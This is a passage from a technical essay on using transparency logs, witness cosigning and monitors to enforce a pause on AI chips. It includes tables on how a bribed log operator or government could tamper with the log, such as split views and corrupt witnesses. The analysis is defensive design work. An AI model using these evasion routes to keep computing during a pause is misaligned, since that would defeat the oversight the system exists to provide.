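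If IANA has lost the old key, it can't revoke it, because a revocation must be signed with that key. Operators then have to install the new key by hand.

The internet keeps working in the meantime because Verisign holds signatures covering at least the next 33 days, just enough for the 48 hours and the 30 days. Chip signers can't do the same, because if data centres held a month of authorizations in reserve, a pause would take a month to begin. With only a week's worth in reserve, a 30-day wait for C's new key would leave the world's AI chips idle for about three weeks.

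C can escape this dilemma by logging a spare key long before it needs one. The spare sits in a safe while the waiting period runs out, and others have plenty of time to ask questions about it. After a theft, C can start using it the same day. The waits could then vary with the danger:

| Change | Wait |
|---|---|
| Revoking a key | None |
| Switching to a spare logged at least 30 days ago | None |
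| Appointing a key that nobody has seen before | 30 days |
| Adding a signer or changing the quorum | 90 days |

Revocation needs no delay because it can only stop chips, which C can already do by not signing. Chips could enforce the 30 days themselves using the witnesses' timestamps, just as they could enforce notice of a weekly authorization.

But chips don't read the log, so they would keep accepting a stolen key until its delegation expired. One remedy is for each signer's weekly authorization to list the working keys of all three signers, and for chips to run only if the three lists match. Once C revokes C-1, A and B list the spare instead, and a signature that a thief makes with C-1 no longer matches their lists. A and B can't use the lists to remove C, since any key they list for C still needs a delegation from C's wired keys. A scheme with one signer has no other signers to list a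 replacement key, so it would have to rely on short delegations, perhaps of a month, and take its wired keys out of the vault more often.

### Logging the software that does the checking

Petrie's earlier proposal for an off-switch relied on firmware, and whoever signs the updates can change that firmware. The manufacturer could send one customer a version that skips the check. That customer's chips would then keep running during a pause, and the log of authorizations would show no sign of it.

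Binary transparency, the logging of software releases, deals with this kind of targeted update. There are several working examples besides Apple's log for its cloud servers:

- Google runs a checksum database for the programming language Go. It records the name, version and hash of every published package that passes through Google's download service. According to Valsorda, Go's standard tool checks an inclusion proof for each package it downloads, and the packages' authors don't have to manage any keys.
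- Sigstore is a service for signing open-source software. A developer creates a key for a single use, gets a certificate that ties it to an online identity such as an e-mail address, signs the release and logs the signature. The project brought out a redesigned version of its log in 2025.
- For Pixel phones from the Pixel 6 onwards, Google logs a hash of each official system image. Owners can compare it with the software on their phone, but they have to run the check themselves.

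Go's approach is the best model for chips because the check is automatic and covers everyone. Voluntary signing tends to fail. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that publishers sign fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, even though the site supports signing. They propose using Sigstore for models too, so that users could be sure of getting the same version as everyone else and publishers could look for signatures they never made.

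An AI chip could check that its firmware has been logged each time it starts. The chip's first instructions are in permanent memory, which no update can change. These instructions would load firmware only if it came with the manufacturer's signature and a proof of logging. A special version of the firmware for one customer would then have to appear in the public log, where anyone could ask what it was for.

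The log entry should include hashes of the firmware, its source code and the instructions for building it. An independent laboratory can then build the firmware itself and see whether it gets the same result. Manufacturers will want to keep the source code confidential, so they might show it only to two or three laboratories in different countries.

Old releases are another weakness. A three-year-old version with a known flaw in its check is still in the log, and its proof is still valid. The chip therefore needs a counter that can only go up, so that it can refuse any version older than a set minimum. Designers can build one from antifuses, which are links that a chip can alter once and never restore. Petrie estimates that a counter for daily licences over five years would take about 2,000 antifuse bits. Raising the minimum firmware version once a month for five years would take 60 bits.

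### A rotation, entry by entry

Suppose C's working key, C-1, is valid until the end of week 26, and C wants C-2 to take over. There are three batches of chips in use. Leaving out the weekly authorizations, the log might contain these entries:

```
K1  Mon, week 16  notice       C will create C-2 on Monday of week 18; script 5b0d...
K2  Mon, week 18  creation     C-2 has hash e41a..., made in HSM 3; film 77c2...
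K3  Mon, week 18  backup       one encrypted copy of C-2, in HSM 4 at C's second site
K4  Tue, week 18  delegation   C-2 may sign for C, weeks 27 to 52, batches 1 to 3
K5  Thu, week 26  activation   C-2 has signed for week 27
K6  Mon, week 27  revocation   C-1 is no longer valid
K7  Wed, week 28  destruction  C-1 erased from HSMs 1 and 2; film c093...
```

K1 gives A, B and anyone else two weeks to read the script and send observers. At the ceremony, the observers write down the new key's hash shown on the screen, and they later compare it with K2. K3 fixes the number of official copies at two, so a third copy would show that C had broken its commitment.

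K4 is the only one of these entries that chips read, so it contains all of C-2 rather than just its hash. C signs K4 with its wired keys for all three batches, and with C-2 to show that the new key works. Readers compare the batches K4 covers with the register. If K4 covered only batch 2, they would have two months to ask why. If the factory ships a fourth batch in week 20, C has to log another delegation for that batch.

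The timestamps on K4 are 62 days before the start of week 27, well over the 30 days the chips require. On Thursday of week 26, A and B list C-2 as C's key for the first time, and C signs with it. K6 makes clear that C-1 should no longer be used, so a signature from C-1 for week 28 would suggest theft or cheating. After K7, it would suggest that somebody had kept a copy of the key.

Suppose a delegation for an unknown key, C-9, appears on Tuesday of week 21. The signatures from C's wired keys are valid, but there was no notice, creation entry or film, and C's staff know nothing about it. The chips won't accept C-9 for another 30 days, which gives C time to warn A and B. They keep C-9 off their lists, so it is never used to run a chip. But a thief must have C's wired keys, and nobody can remove those from chips already in use. A and B will have to check for keys like C-9 every week until the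 last of those chips wears out.

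## Protecting the log from tampering

A and B can catch a planted key like C-9 only if they are reading the same log that the chips rely on. A chip receives only a tree head, a few hashes and some signatures from the log, all through its owner, who may be the one cheating. Whoever controls the log's signing key could therefore prepare one version of the log for the chips and another for the public.

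### How each attack would show

Suppose again that a one-year pause starts in week 10 and that all three signers have secretly signed authorizations for one government. The government's chips still demand proof of logging, so it bribes the log's operator. The operator, or anyone who has taken over the operator's machines, could try the following:

| Attack | What the attacker does | What gives it away |
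|---|---|---|
| Altering old entries | Replaces C's week-two signature a year later | No consistency proof connects the new tree to a tree head that somebody saved |
| Split view | Shows the chips one tree and the public another | Two tree heads that no proof can connect, if anybody ever holds both |
| Rolling back | Restores last month's backup and lets the log grow differently from there | The log shrinks, or has two different roots for the same size |
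| Freezing | Serves Monday's tree head all week | The latest timestamp gets old |
| Rejecting entries | Discards C's signature | An empty slot here and a full one in other logs |
| Stealing the log's key | Signs tree heads on another machine | Nothing in the genuine log, only a stray tree head elsewhere |

Altering old entries is the least promising way to tamper with the log, because even one outsider who saved an earlier tree head can expose it. Rolling the log back to an earlier state is harder to judge, because an honest administrator who restores a backup after a disk failure may produce the same conflicting tree heads as someone who is cheating.

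Freezing the log can help a thief. If C revokes C-1 on Tuesday and the operator keeps serving Monday's tree head, A and B will still list C-1 as C's key. In Sigsum's original design, witnesses guard against this by cosigning only tree heads that are at most five minutes old.

The government in the example needs a split view, in which its chips get a tree with the secret authorizations for week 10 and everyone else gets a tree with three refusals. Both trees would have valid consistency proofs. Someone who stole the log's key could create the same split without the operator knowing.

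### Witnesses who check first

People can catch a split view by comparing tree heads afterwards, but this doesn't help an AI chip, because the attacker always controls its internet connection and the chip can never reach anyone to compare with. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) pointed out this problem for any victim whose connection the attacker controls.

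Their remedy is to have independent witnesses check every statement before anyone accepts it. For a log, each witness does very little:

1. It stores the size and root of the last tree head it cosigned, which take up 40 bytes.
2. When the operator sends a new tree head, it checks the log's signature, the time and the consistency proof.
3. If all three are in order, it signs the new tree head, adds the time and replaces the stored one.

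The witness doesn't have to know whether an authorization was proper. It only has to refuse to sign two versions of history.

Syta and colleagues wanted thousands of witnesses to cosign each statement. Collecting separate cosignatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, so they combined them into a single signature of about 100 bytes, with a note of which witnesses were missing. In their tests, 8,000 witnesses cosigned a statement in about two seconds. Adding the scheme to an existing certificate log required changing 315 lines of code. Ten or so witnesses could be enough for a chip log, so it could use separate signatures, which are simpler to check.

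Sigsum built a version of this into its logs. More recently, public witness networks have begun to compile shared lists of logs, so new log operators should not have to recruit witnesses one by one. In October 2025 Möller mentioned a test list from one of these networks, and the list's name suggests 4,000 logs and ten requests a second. A witness that serves thousands of unrelated logs has little reason to favour anyone in a dispute over AI chips. But it may not want to serve a log for AI chips, because its downtime could help to stop the world's AI computing.

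### A signing device that remembers

Möller also built a prototype that protects the log's own key. It runs on the same small USB device as the tool that signs only logged statements. The prototype stores the last tree head it accepted and moves to a larger one only if it receives a valid consistency proof. An intruder who takes over the log's server can add entries, but can't get a signature on an altered version of the old ones. Each signature takes about 0.7 seconds.

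The device has to write to its memory every time the log grows, and this kind of memory wears out. Möller spreads the writes across the memory so that it should last for almost 200 million updates, or about 60 years at one update every ten seconds.

An attacker with physical access is harder to stop. Someone who can copy the memory chip and restore the copy later can return the device to an earlier, smaller tree and have it sign a different continuation. Erasing the memory doesn't help the attacker, because that destroys a random number the key depends on. For the same reason, the log's key is lost if the device fails, so chips need an approved way to accept a replacement log.

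The device protects an honest operator from hackers, but a bribed operator can tamper with it in private. It would be more useful if the witnesses used it, because an attacker would then have to tamper with hardware at several organizations. Möller had considered a witness version but had not built one, and speed is a problem for witnesses that serve many logs.

### Choosing the quorum

Let *n* be the number of witnesses and *k* the quorum, the number of cosignatures that a chip requires. Suppose the operator has bribed, hacked or coerced *c* witnesses into cosigning both versions of the log. The others are honest and will each cosign only one version, but the operator can choose which one to show them. Say *h1* of them see the chips' version and *h2* see the public's:

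```
chips' version:      c + h1 ≥ k
public's version:    c + h2 ≥ k
honest witnesses:    h1 + h2 = n − c
```

Adding the first two lines gives 2*c* + *h1* + *h2* ≥ 2*k*, and substituting the third gives *c* ≥ 2*k* − *n*. With nine witnesses and a quorum of six, the operator needs at least three corrupt witnesses. The operator shows one version of the log to three of the honest witnesses and a different version to the other three. The corrupt witnesses sign both, so each version gets six cosignatures. The honest witnesses have followed the rules, since each has seen a log that only grew.

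Monitors can make this attack riskier by collecting the latest tree head from every witness and comparing them. The tree heads from the three honest witnesses who cosigned the chips' version would then reveal it. To keep that version hidden, the operator would need all *k* of its cosignatures (six here) to come from corrupt witnesses. But chips can't make this comparison, so three corrupt witnesses would still be enough to start the government's machines, at least until somebody noticed.

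Witnesses can also stop the chips by refusing to cosign. If *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse (four here), only *k* − 1 remain, one fewer than required.

| Quorum out of 9 | Corrupt witnesses needed for a split view | Corrupt witnesses needed if monitors compare all nine | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

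If a quorum were only four of the nine witnesses, the operator could show one version of the log to four honest witnesses and a different version to another four, and both versions would reach a quorum. Requiring all nine would prevent this, but any single witness could then halt the chips by refusing to sign.

To tolerate *f* bad witnesses, whether they cheat or refuse, a log needs both 2*k* − *n* and *n* − *k* + 1 to be larger than *f*. This is possible only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1, a limit that Syta and colleagues cite from earlier work on unreliable computers. Nine witnesses can therefore tolerate two bad ones. Adding one more organization as a tenth witness and raising the quorum to seven would let the log tolerate three bad ones, because a split view and a shutdown would then each take four.

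I would not build a chip that relies on monitors to compare every witness, although designers who trust monitors to do this need only 2*f* + 1 witnesses to tolerate *f* bad ones. For example, nine witnesses with a quorum of five could tolerate four bad ones.

 A single corrupt witness would be enough to make a secret authorization work, and the comparison would come only after the machines had started.

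### New hands on the off-switch

Before logging became mandatory, A, B and C could each stop the chips. Now the log's operator can too, and so can any four of the nine witnesses (126 possible groups). None of them has to announce a decision. A hacker could also stop the chips by taking four witnesses offline.

Sigsum's designers accept this risk, writing that an attacker "can at best deny service" unless enough witnesses are corrupt. Denying service would delay a software update, but it could shut down AI chips worldwide, which may be just what the attacker wants.

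A court could also order a log operator to sign a second version of the log and keep quiet about it. Sigsum's threat model cites a similar case from 2016, in which the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write and sign special software for the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. A log operator whose key was in a device like Möller's could answer that the device won't sign a second version, though the court might then order the operator to tamper with the device.

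Witnesses in one country should therefore count as one witness. With a quorum of six out of nine, a government that controls three witnesses and the operator can arrange a split view, and one that controls four witnesses can stop the chips. No country should host more than two, so the nine witnesses must be spread across at least five countries. Close allies may need to share that limit. Spreading witnesses across countries isn't enough, since nine witnesses in nine countries that all rent servers from one American cloud company may all be subject to an order from one American judge. Witnesses that all run the same software can also fail together.

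### How real logs have failed

Accidents have ended far more certificate logs than attacks have. In the 2025 talk *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures since 2016, 16 of which ended the log. Only one was a security compromise.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator issued receipts for certificates and never added them | 6 | 6 |
| Operator added certificates too late | 5 | 0 |
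| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Conflicting tree heads | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry that didn't match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Stolen or exposed private key | 1 | 1 |

Some of these accidents looked just like attacks. In 2016 one operator used a real log's key for a test log, so the same key signed two different histories. In 2017 a botched database recovery also led to conflicting tree heads.

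*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how one entry in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log failed to match the tree. A monitoring program found that the log's first 65,569,149 entries did not produce the root that DigiCert had signed. Ayer took the correct hash of the faulty entry and flipped its bits one at a time until the result matched the tree. A single bit had changed before DigiCert signed the tree head, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. DigiCert could not repair the log, because it would have had to find an entry that matched the wrong hash. A chip log's operator should compute each root on two separate machines before signing it.

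#### DigiCert in 2025

DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log lost entries in March 2025 when its database became overloaded. The company found that the disks could handle 10,000 operations a second but needed to handle at least 20,000 (Blevins, 2025, *DigiCert working to address log issues*). Alerts had arrived for days, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

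DigiCert warned that the same could happen to its Yeti 2025 log, which had 1.25 billion entries. The company had tested its software only up to a billion. On 29 April, DigiCert stopped accepting new entries (Blevins, 2025, *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*). Monitors were downloading so much that the log could not add certificates fast enough, and the monitors had backlogs too. The log reopened on 2 May, after DigiCert added 12 database servers. In July, Chrome's developers announced that they were retiring it because of "unrecoverable errors" (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

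Websites with the usual receipts embedded in their certificates did not have to do anything, because Chrome still counts a retired log's older receipts if at least one other receipt comes from a log it hasn't retired. AI chips that depended on a single log would not have had that fallback. Yeti's closure lasted a little over three days, and the soft-pause timetable leaves three and a half days between the deadline and the shutdown.

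#### Cloudflare's missing data

Cloudflare's failure in July 2025 is the most instructive for a chip log. The company had just submitted a group of new logs, Raio, for approval by Chrome and Apple. A bug let one of them keep running after two consecutive storage errors, and part of its data was permanently lost. Ayer found the gap. Valenta (2025) explained in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* that Cloudflare's own monitor had detected it within an hour but sent no alert. Browsers did not yet rely on the log, and Cloudflare replaced it within a week.

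An operator could also deliberately withhold the text of the government's three secret authorizations and claim that a storage fault had destroyed it. The tree would still contain their hashes, and the proofs of logging would be valid, but nobody else could retrieve the authorizations. Witnesses who check only consistency proofs would not notice.

The best defence is for witnesses to cosign a tree head only after saving their own copies of the new entries. This is easy for weekly authorizations. For a log of per-chip licences, specialized mirrors could keep the copies. Möller suggests that a log's signing device could require the mirrors' signatures before it signs.

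Ayer recommends that operators store a signed tree head before issuing any receipt, keep entries in plain files instead of databases, and use software that detects a reused key. These steps would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. A log with 156 authorizations a year would avoid most of the other failures because its load would always be light. But a log of every per-chip licence would receive 1.25 billion entries, as many as Yeti had, in 15 hours.

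Certificate logs are also short-lived by design. DigiCert announced that it would switch off a group of expired logs on 4 June 2026 (Roos, 2026), and Valsorda asked it to archive some of them first. Chips may run for a decade, so a chip log needs a successor that starts by recording the old log's final root. It also needs several libraries to keep the old entries.

### Keeping the chips running when a log fails

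If chips accept a proof from any one of five logs, they can still be authorized when one log's operator is broken or hostile. This doesn't make it easier for the government to cheat, provided all five logs use the same nine witnesses. The government could choose the most corruptible operator, but that operator can't produce a split view without the witnesses, so the government would still have to corrupt three of them. Monitors have more to read, but the extra work is small when authorizations are weekly.

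Extra logs don't help when four witnesses refuse to cosign, because those witnesses can refuse all five logs. Adding three spare witnesses isn't a safe fix either. The list would then have twelve witnesses, and if six cosignatures were still enough, an operator could show each half a different log without corrupting anyone.

Spares should instead replace particular witnesses, and the signers should start replacing a witness as soon as it fails. If a new list of witnesses needs cosignatures from six of the nine old ones, and four have closed down, the remaining five can't approve it. The weekly timetable also gives witnesses whose internet connections are under attack until Sunday night to deliver their cosignatures.

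An emergency rule could let the chips run without a proof if all three signers agreed. But that would remove the protection against collusion by all three signers, which the proof is meant to expose. Designers could limit the damage by giving each chip, say, four emergency weeks in its lifetime and having it burn an antifuse for each one used. A favoured government could then cheat for up to four weeks, but the world would have a month to repair a broken log. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how fast AI is advancing during the pause.

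#### Using a blockchain

Buterin's idea of publishing the signatures on a blockchain would remove the single operator. Keeping an entry out of Ethereum for long would take the cooperation of most validators. Ethereum treats a block as final once validators with two-thirds of the deposited money have voted for it. To finalize two conflicting versions, validators with at least one-third of the deposits would have to vote for both, and they would lose money for it. Validators with slightly more than one-third can stop blocks from becoming final by not voting, at least for a while. These proportions are the same as with six witnesses out of nine, but Ethereum counts deposits instead of organizations, so a rich government could buy voting power.

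The harder problem is that a chip would have to check that the blockchain's rules were followed, and those rules change. Ethereum's developers update them every year or so, and everyone who follows the chain installs new software, which a fixed circuit can't do. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) reports a proposed upgrade that would be an even larger change, replacing three of Ethereum's main cryptographic tools, including both of its signature schemes. A chip built to check Ethereum in 2026 might be unable to check it after that upgrade.

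A blockchain is more useful to people monitoring the log than to the chips. The log's operator could post each week's root there for a small fee, and monitors could compare it with the roots that the witnesses cosigned. The chips would not have to read the blockchain, so they could keep running if it failed.

### What happens when the cryptography ages

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA said AI companies had reported discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not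 name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

Specialists disagree about whether 256-bit elliptic curves have been broken. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that they are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA asked organizations to look for a set of algorithms that includes P-256, the usual curve for ECDSA, and Ed25519, while it still accepts the larger curve P-384 and another scheme, RSA, as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving out Ed25519 doesn't mean that it is insecure.

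A designer of AI chips should plan for the possibility that Valsorda is right. Sigsum's signatures would then be insecure, and probably those in Petrie's main design too. Someone who could work out private keys from public ones could forge authorizations, tree heads and cosignatures. The quorum would offer no protection, because the forger could produce the witnesses' cosignatures without corrupting any of them.

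#### What a broken signature leaves intact

The hash tree would survive. Neither the companies' statement nor the NSA's list points to a weakness in SHA-256. If somebody forged a signature from C in 2031 and dated it to week two, it would pass verification, but it wouldn't be in the tree whose root a journalist saved in week two, so it couldn't have been in the log then. C would also find it hard to disown a real signature as a forgery if the log shows that it existed years before anyone could forge one.

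This works only if people can still tell which root is genuine without relying on the old signatures. The operator and witnesses should therefore sign the latest root again with a newer scheme before the old one fails. One new signature from each covers the whole history, because the root commits to every entry. If SHA-256 began to weaken, the operator would have to hash every entry again with a replacement hash function. That would take seconds for weekly authorizations, but for five years of per-chip licences it would mean reading at least 465 terabytes.

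#### Chips that can't change their minds

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives websites a little over three months before Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. But nobody can retire a P-256 key this way if it is built into a chip's circuits, so the chip would keep accepting forgeries until it wore out.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) calls the ability to change algorithms the real measure of readiness. Sigsum's designers deliberately left that ability out because a system with only one option is simpler and gives attackers less to exploit. For chips, a reasonable compromise is to build in two unrelated signature schemes and require a valid signature from each. If one scheme breaks, nobody has to switch it off, because an attacker would still need a valid signature from the other.

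Relying on a new signature scheme alone would be unwise. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attack from July that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA, which NIST has standardized, is more trusted. At its smallest signature size, three signers, one log and six witnesses would together produce about 24 kilobytes of signatures a week. That is easy to deliver, but the circuit that checks the signatures would be much larger than Petrie's.

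Petrie's mixture of block types already protects against a forger who can break only ECDSA, but the witnesses would have to cosign with every signature scheme in the mixture. Otherwise, three colluding signers could validly sign all the blocks and forge the witnesses' cosignatures.

Hash-based signatures may suit the wired keys best. Their security depends only on a hash function, and a block that checks inclusion proofs already has a circuit for SHA-256. The most compact kinds limit the number of signatures per key, and the signer must never use the same part of a key twice, which makes backups risky. They would be a poor choice for signing billions of licences, but a wired key that is only used to appoint C's working keys might be needed just twice a year.

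## Monitoring the log

Witnesses check that the log only grows, but they don't judge what is in it. If three authorizations for week 10 are logged during a pause, nine honest witnesses will cosign the tree head and the chips will start. Someone therefore has to check the entries themselves. Sigstore's *Rekor Log Monitor*, the guide to a program that monitors Sigstore's own log, describes such logs as "tamper-evident but not tamper-proof".

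### The monitor's routine

A monitor is usually a program that runs every few minutes and sends a message to a person when something looks wrong. For the soft pause, each run might go like this:

1. Fetch the newest tree head and check the log's signature, the witnesses' cosignatures and the time.
2. Check that the new tree head is consistent with the one saved from the last run.
3. Ask every witness for the latest tree head it has cosigned, and check that all of them belong to one history.
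4. Download the new entries and recompute the root from them.
5. Compare each entry with the signing calendar and with the list that each signer publishes of everything it has signed.
6. Raise an alarm if anything doesn't match, then save the tree head for next time.

Recomputing the root catches an operator who leaves an entry out of the download, because the remaining entries won't produce the signed root. Recomputation can also replace the consistency proof. A monitor that has read the first six entries of the eight-entry log needs to store only *h1234* and *h56*. When entries 7 and 8 arrive, it hashes them to get *h78* and computes H(*h1234*, H(*h56*, *h78*)). If the result equals the new root, the first six entries are unchanged. After ten years and 1,560 entries, the monitor would need to store four hashes.

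A monitor has to keep a record of the log's last verified state between runs. *FT Monitor*, a program for watching a log of firmware releases, saves the last entry it verified so that it can follow a single version of the log. According to the manual page for Debian's *sigsum-monitor*, Sigsum's basic monitor doesn't save anything between runs or verify cosignatures. If an operator rewrote the log while this program was off, it would start again on the new version without reporting the change. *sigmon*, which Sigsum lists as the most complete monitor it knows of, saves its state and verifies cosignatures but is still under development. Whoever sets up a chip log should expect to pay for a more robust program.

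Sigsum's basic monitor looks for new entries every ten minutes by default, and Sigstore recommends running its monitor every hour. The shorter interval works better against a government that logs its authorizations at the last moment, but an hourly check is enough if chips require two days' notice.

### What should set off an alarm

Sigsum reduces the monitor's job to one question about each new signature: "Was that signature expected?" For weekly authorizations, the monitor can answer mostly by checking the calendar. The calendar has to change when a pause begins, so that from week 10 the monitor expects three refusals every Thursday and treats an authorization as an anomaly.

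| Alarm | Example | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected signature | A, B and C authorize week 12 during a pause | They have ended the pause and not yet updated the calendar |
| Early signature | C signs for week 30 in week 8 | Somebody typed the wrong week |
| Duplicate signature | C signs two different authorizations for week two | C corrected a mistake |
| Missing signature | C's slot is empty on Thursday at noon | A flood in the server room |
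| Unknown key | A delegation to C-9, with no notice or film | C logged its entries in the wrong order |
| Skipped sequence number | C's entry 4 follows entry 2 | Entry 3 has reached only some of the logs |
| Old tree head | The newest one dates from yesterday | The log's server is down |
| Conflicting tree heads | Two roots for the same number of entries | The operator restored a backup |

The calendar and the signers' own lists reveal different kinds of cheating. If C's list shows 30 signatures and the log has 31 from C, a thief probably has C's key. If all three signers are colluding, their lists will match the log, and only the calendar will show that they were supposed to be refusing to sign.

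Software publishers already use logs to look for theft. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that maintainers of packages for the Go language can get an alert as soon as an unexpected version appears, even if an attacker has hidden the other traces of the release.

### Who has a reason to watch

C will look for signatures made with its stolen key. Chip owners will look for missing signatures, because their chips may sit idle on Monday if a slot in the log is empty on Thursday.

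Owners are less dependable monitors when an extra authorization appears during a pause. An owner who spots one can load it and start computing, and may do so for a few hours before telling anyone. A rival state is more likely to object because it fears a secret restart in another country, but it also has machines of its own and might copy the authorization and say nothing. Journalists have no machines to run and good reason to publish, but few newsrooms would assign someone to watch a log in which nothing happens for years. A free public feed of alarms would alert journalists so that they wouldn't have to watch the log themselves.

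With per-chip licences, only the customers and the auditors can see enough to help.

### How well monitors of web certificates have worked

Most website owners rely on services that download certificate logs and let people search them by name, rather than reading the logs themselves. In 2018, even the smallest set of logs that would cover nearly all certificates was growing by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day.

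Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, asked five of these services for every valid certificate belonging to each of 6,000 websites. There was no complete list to compare the answers with, so they pooled the results from all five services and counted what each one lacked. For the 1,000 most popular sites, the best service missed 12.6% of the pooled certificates and the worst missed 52.3%. For less popular sites, the best service missed 1% or less. The pool was probably incomplete, because it kept growing as the researchers added each service's results.

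Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate runs one of the five services, disputes these findings. In a reply to Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, Ayer wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page answers and had counted some certificates that browsers would reject. Ayer also said they never named a valid certificate that was actually missing from SSLMate's results.

That criticism doesn't affect a smaller experiment in the same paper. Li and colleagues obtained 102 certificates for their own domains, so they knew which certificates the services should find. Four services, including SSLMate's, returned all 102 within eight hours. Facebook's service was still missing 21 of them in early February 2019, three to four weeks after the researchers obtained them.

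A later study, *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), partly supports Ayer. It queried six services about nearly 4,000 domains every day for 52 days in early 2020. Depending on the service, between 8.4% and 65.7% of the 964,050 certificates were missing from the results at least some of the time. But SSLMate's service returned every certificate at least once, and most of its gaps came with an error message. Delays were also common, with new certificates taking about 2 days to appear in the fastest services and sometimes 34 days or more in the slowest.

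Sun and colleagues also found 14 faults and limitations in the services. One service treated uppercase and lowercase letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate for Facebook by requesting it for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". Facebook's own service lost results when they ran to several pages, which accounted for most of the certificates it missed.

Most of these failures happened in the search services, while the logs held the certificates. A monitor of weekly authorizations doesn't need a search service because it can read every entry. A monitor of per-chip licences would need one. A smuggler could then try the same trick by adding a space to a customer's name or changing a letter, so signers should identify customers by a fixed number.

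Sun and colleagues suggest that "watchers" check the monitors by sending several of them the same query and comparing the answers. Their prototype took under three minutes per domain and cost a few cents at most. It usually dismissed certificates that only one or two monitors returned, since these were often irrelevant to the search. A watcher for a chip log should instead follow up on an entry that only one monitor has found, because it may be the most important one. An inclusion proof can confirm whether the entry is in the log.

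### Two warnings that went unread

Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a monitoring service that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but it missed twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of its own public DNS resolver. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued them without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025 and submitted them to public logs. The first public report appeared on the website Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

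Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why the company missed the certificates. Its monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Its staff had no good way to filter alerts and could not review them all by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its domains.

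Outsiders then sent reports to Cloudflare's vulnerability programme on 2 September and early on 3 September, but staff misjudged both. Later that morning, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list. Cloudflare replied 34 minutes after the post and declared an incident 35 minutes after that. By the next day, other readers had found more suspicious Fina certificates, including one for an address belonging to Oracle. Monitors of a chip log should likewise post their alarms publicly as well as send them to the signer.

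Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used them in an attack. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices didn't trust Fina by default, though Windows did. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because most DNS software accepts certificates that nobody has logged. Chips that require proof of logging would remove the need for such luck. But a chip can't distinguish a test from a real authorization if both have valid signatures, so monitors should treat an unannounced test as seriously as a theft.

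The other case was a real interception of Jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service that had servers in Germany. Somebody obtained certificates for the service from Let's Encrypt and used them to read its users' encrypted connections. The first of these certificates dated from April 2023, but the operators learned of the interception only in October. ValdikSS (2023), in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP*, reports that they noticed it because one of the interceptor's certificates had expired and nobody had replaced it, so an attacker who renewed the certificate in time could have continued.

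The operators could have found the certificates by watching the logs. Hugo Landau wrote in *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* that the main alert service was probably too expensive for many volunteers. Landau also wanted tools that report only the certificates an owner didn't request, since a busy site renews its own all the time. Unredacted's *What we're doing in response to the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023) describes how another messaging provider signed up for a second source of alerts so it no longer depended on one.

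### Two hundred false alarms a day

One person can read the 156 entries that three signers produce in a year. If a program checked them first and wrongly flagged 0.01% of them, it would raise a false alarm about once every 64 years.

A log with one entry per chip every 12 hours would receive 2 million entries a day for a million chips. At the same error rate of one false alarm per 10,000 entries, it would produce 200 false alarms a day. Investigating each for ten minutes would take about six full-time staff. If a signer signed one improper licence a day and the program always flagged it, the staff would still have to pick it out from 201 alarms. They would probably start skipping some alarms, as Cloudflare's staff did. If the log had a separate entry for each circuit, there would be 200,000 false alarms a day.

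The monitor can group related alarms, so that if a power cut makes 1,000 chips request new licences at once, it sends one alarm instead of 1,000. Customers' own systems can also match each licence to a request automatically, much as Landau suggested for certificates. A cruder solution is to compare only each customer's totals and ignore small differences, but ignoring differences of up to 1% would miss 1,000 extra chips at a customer with 100,000.

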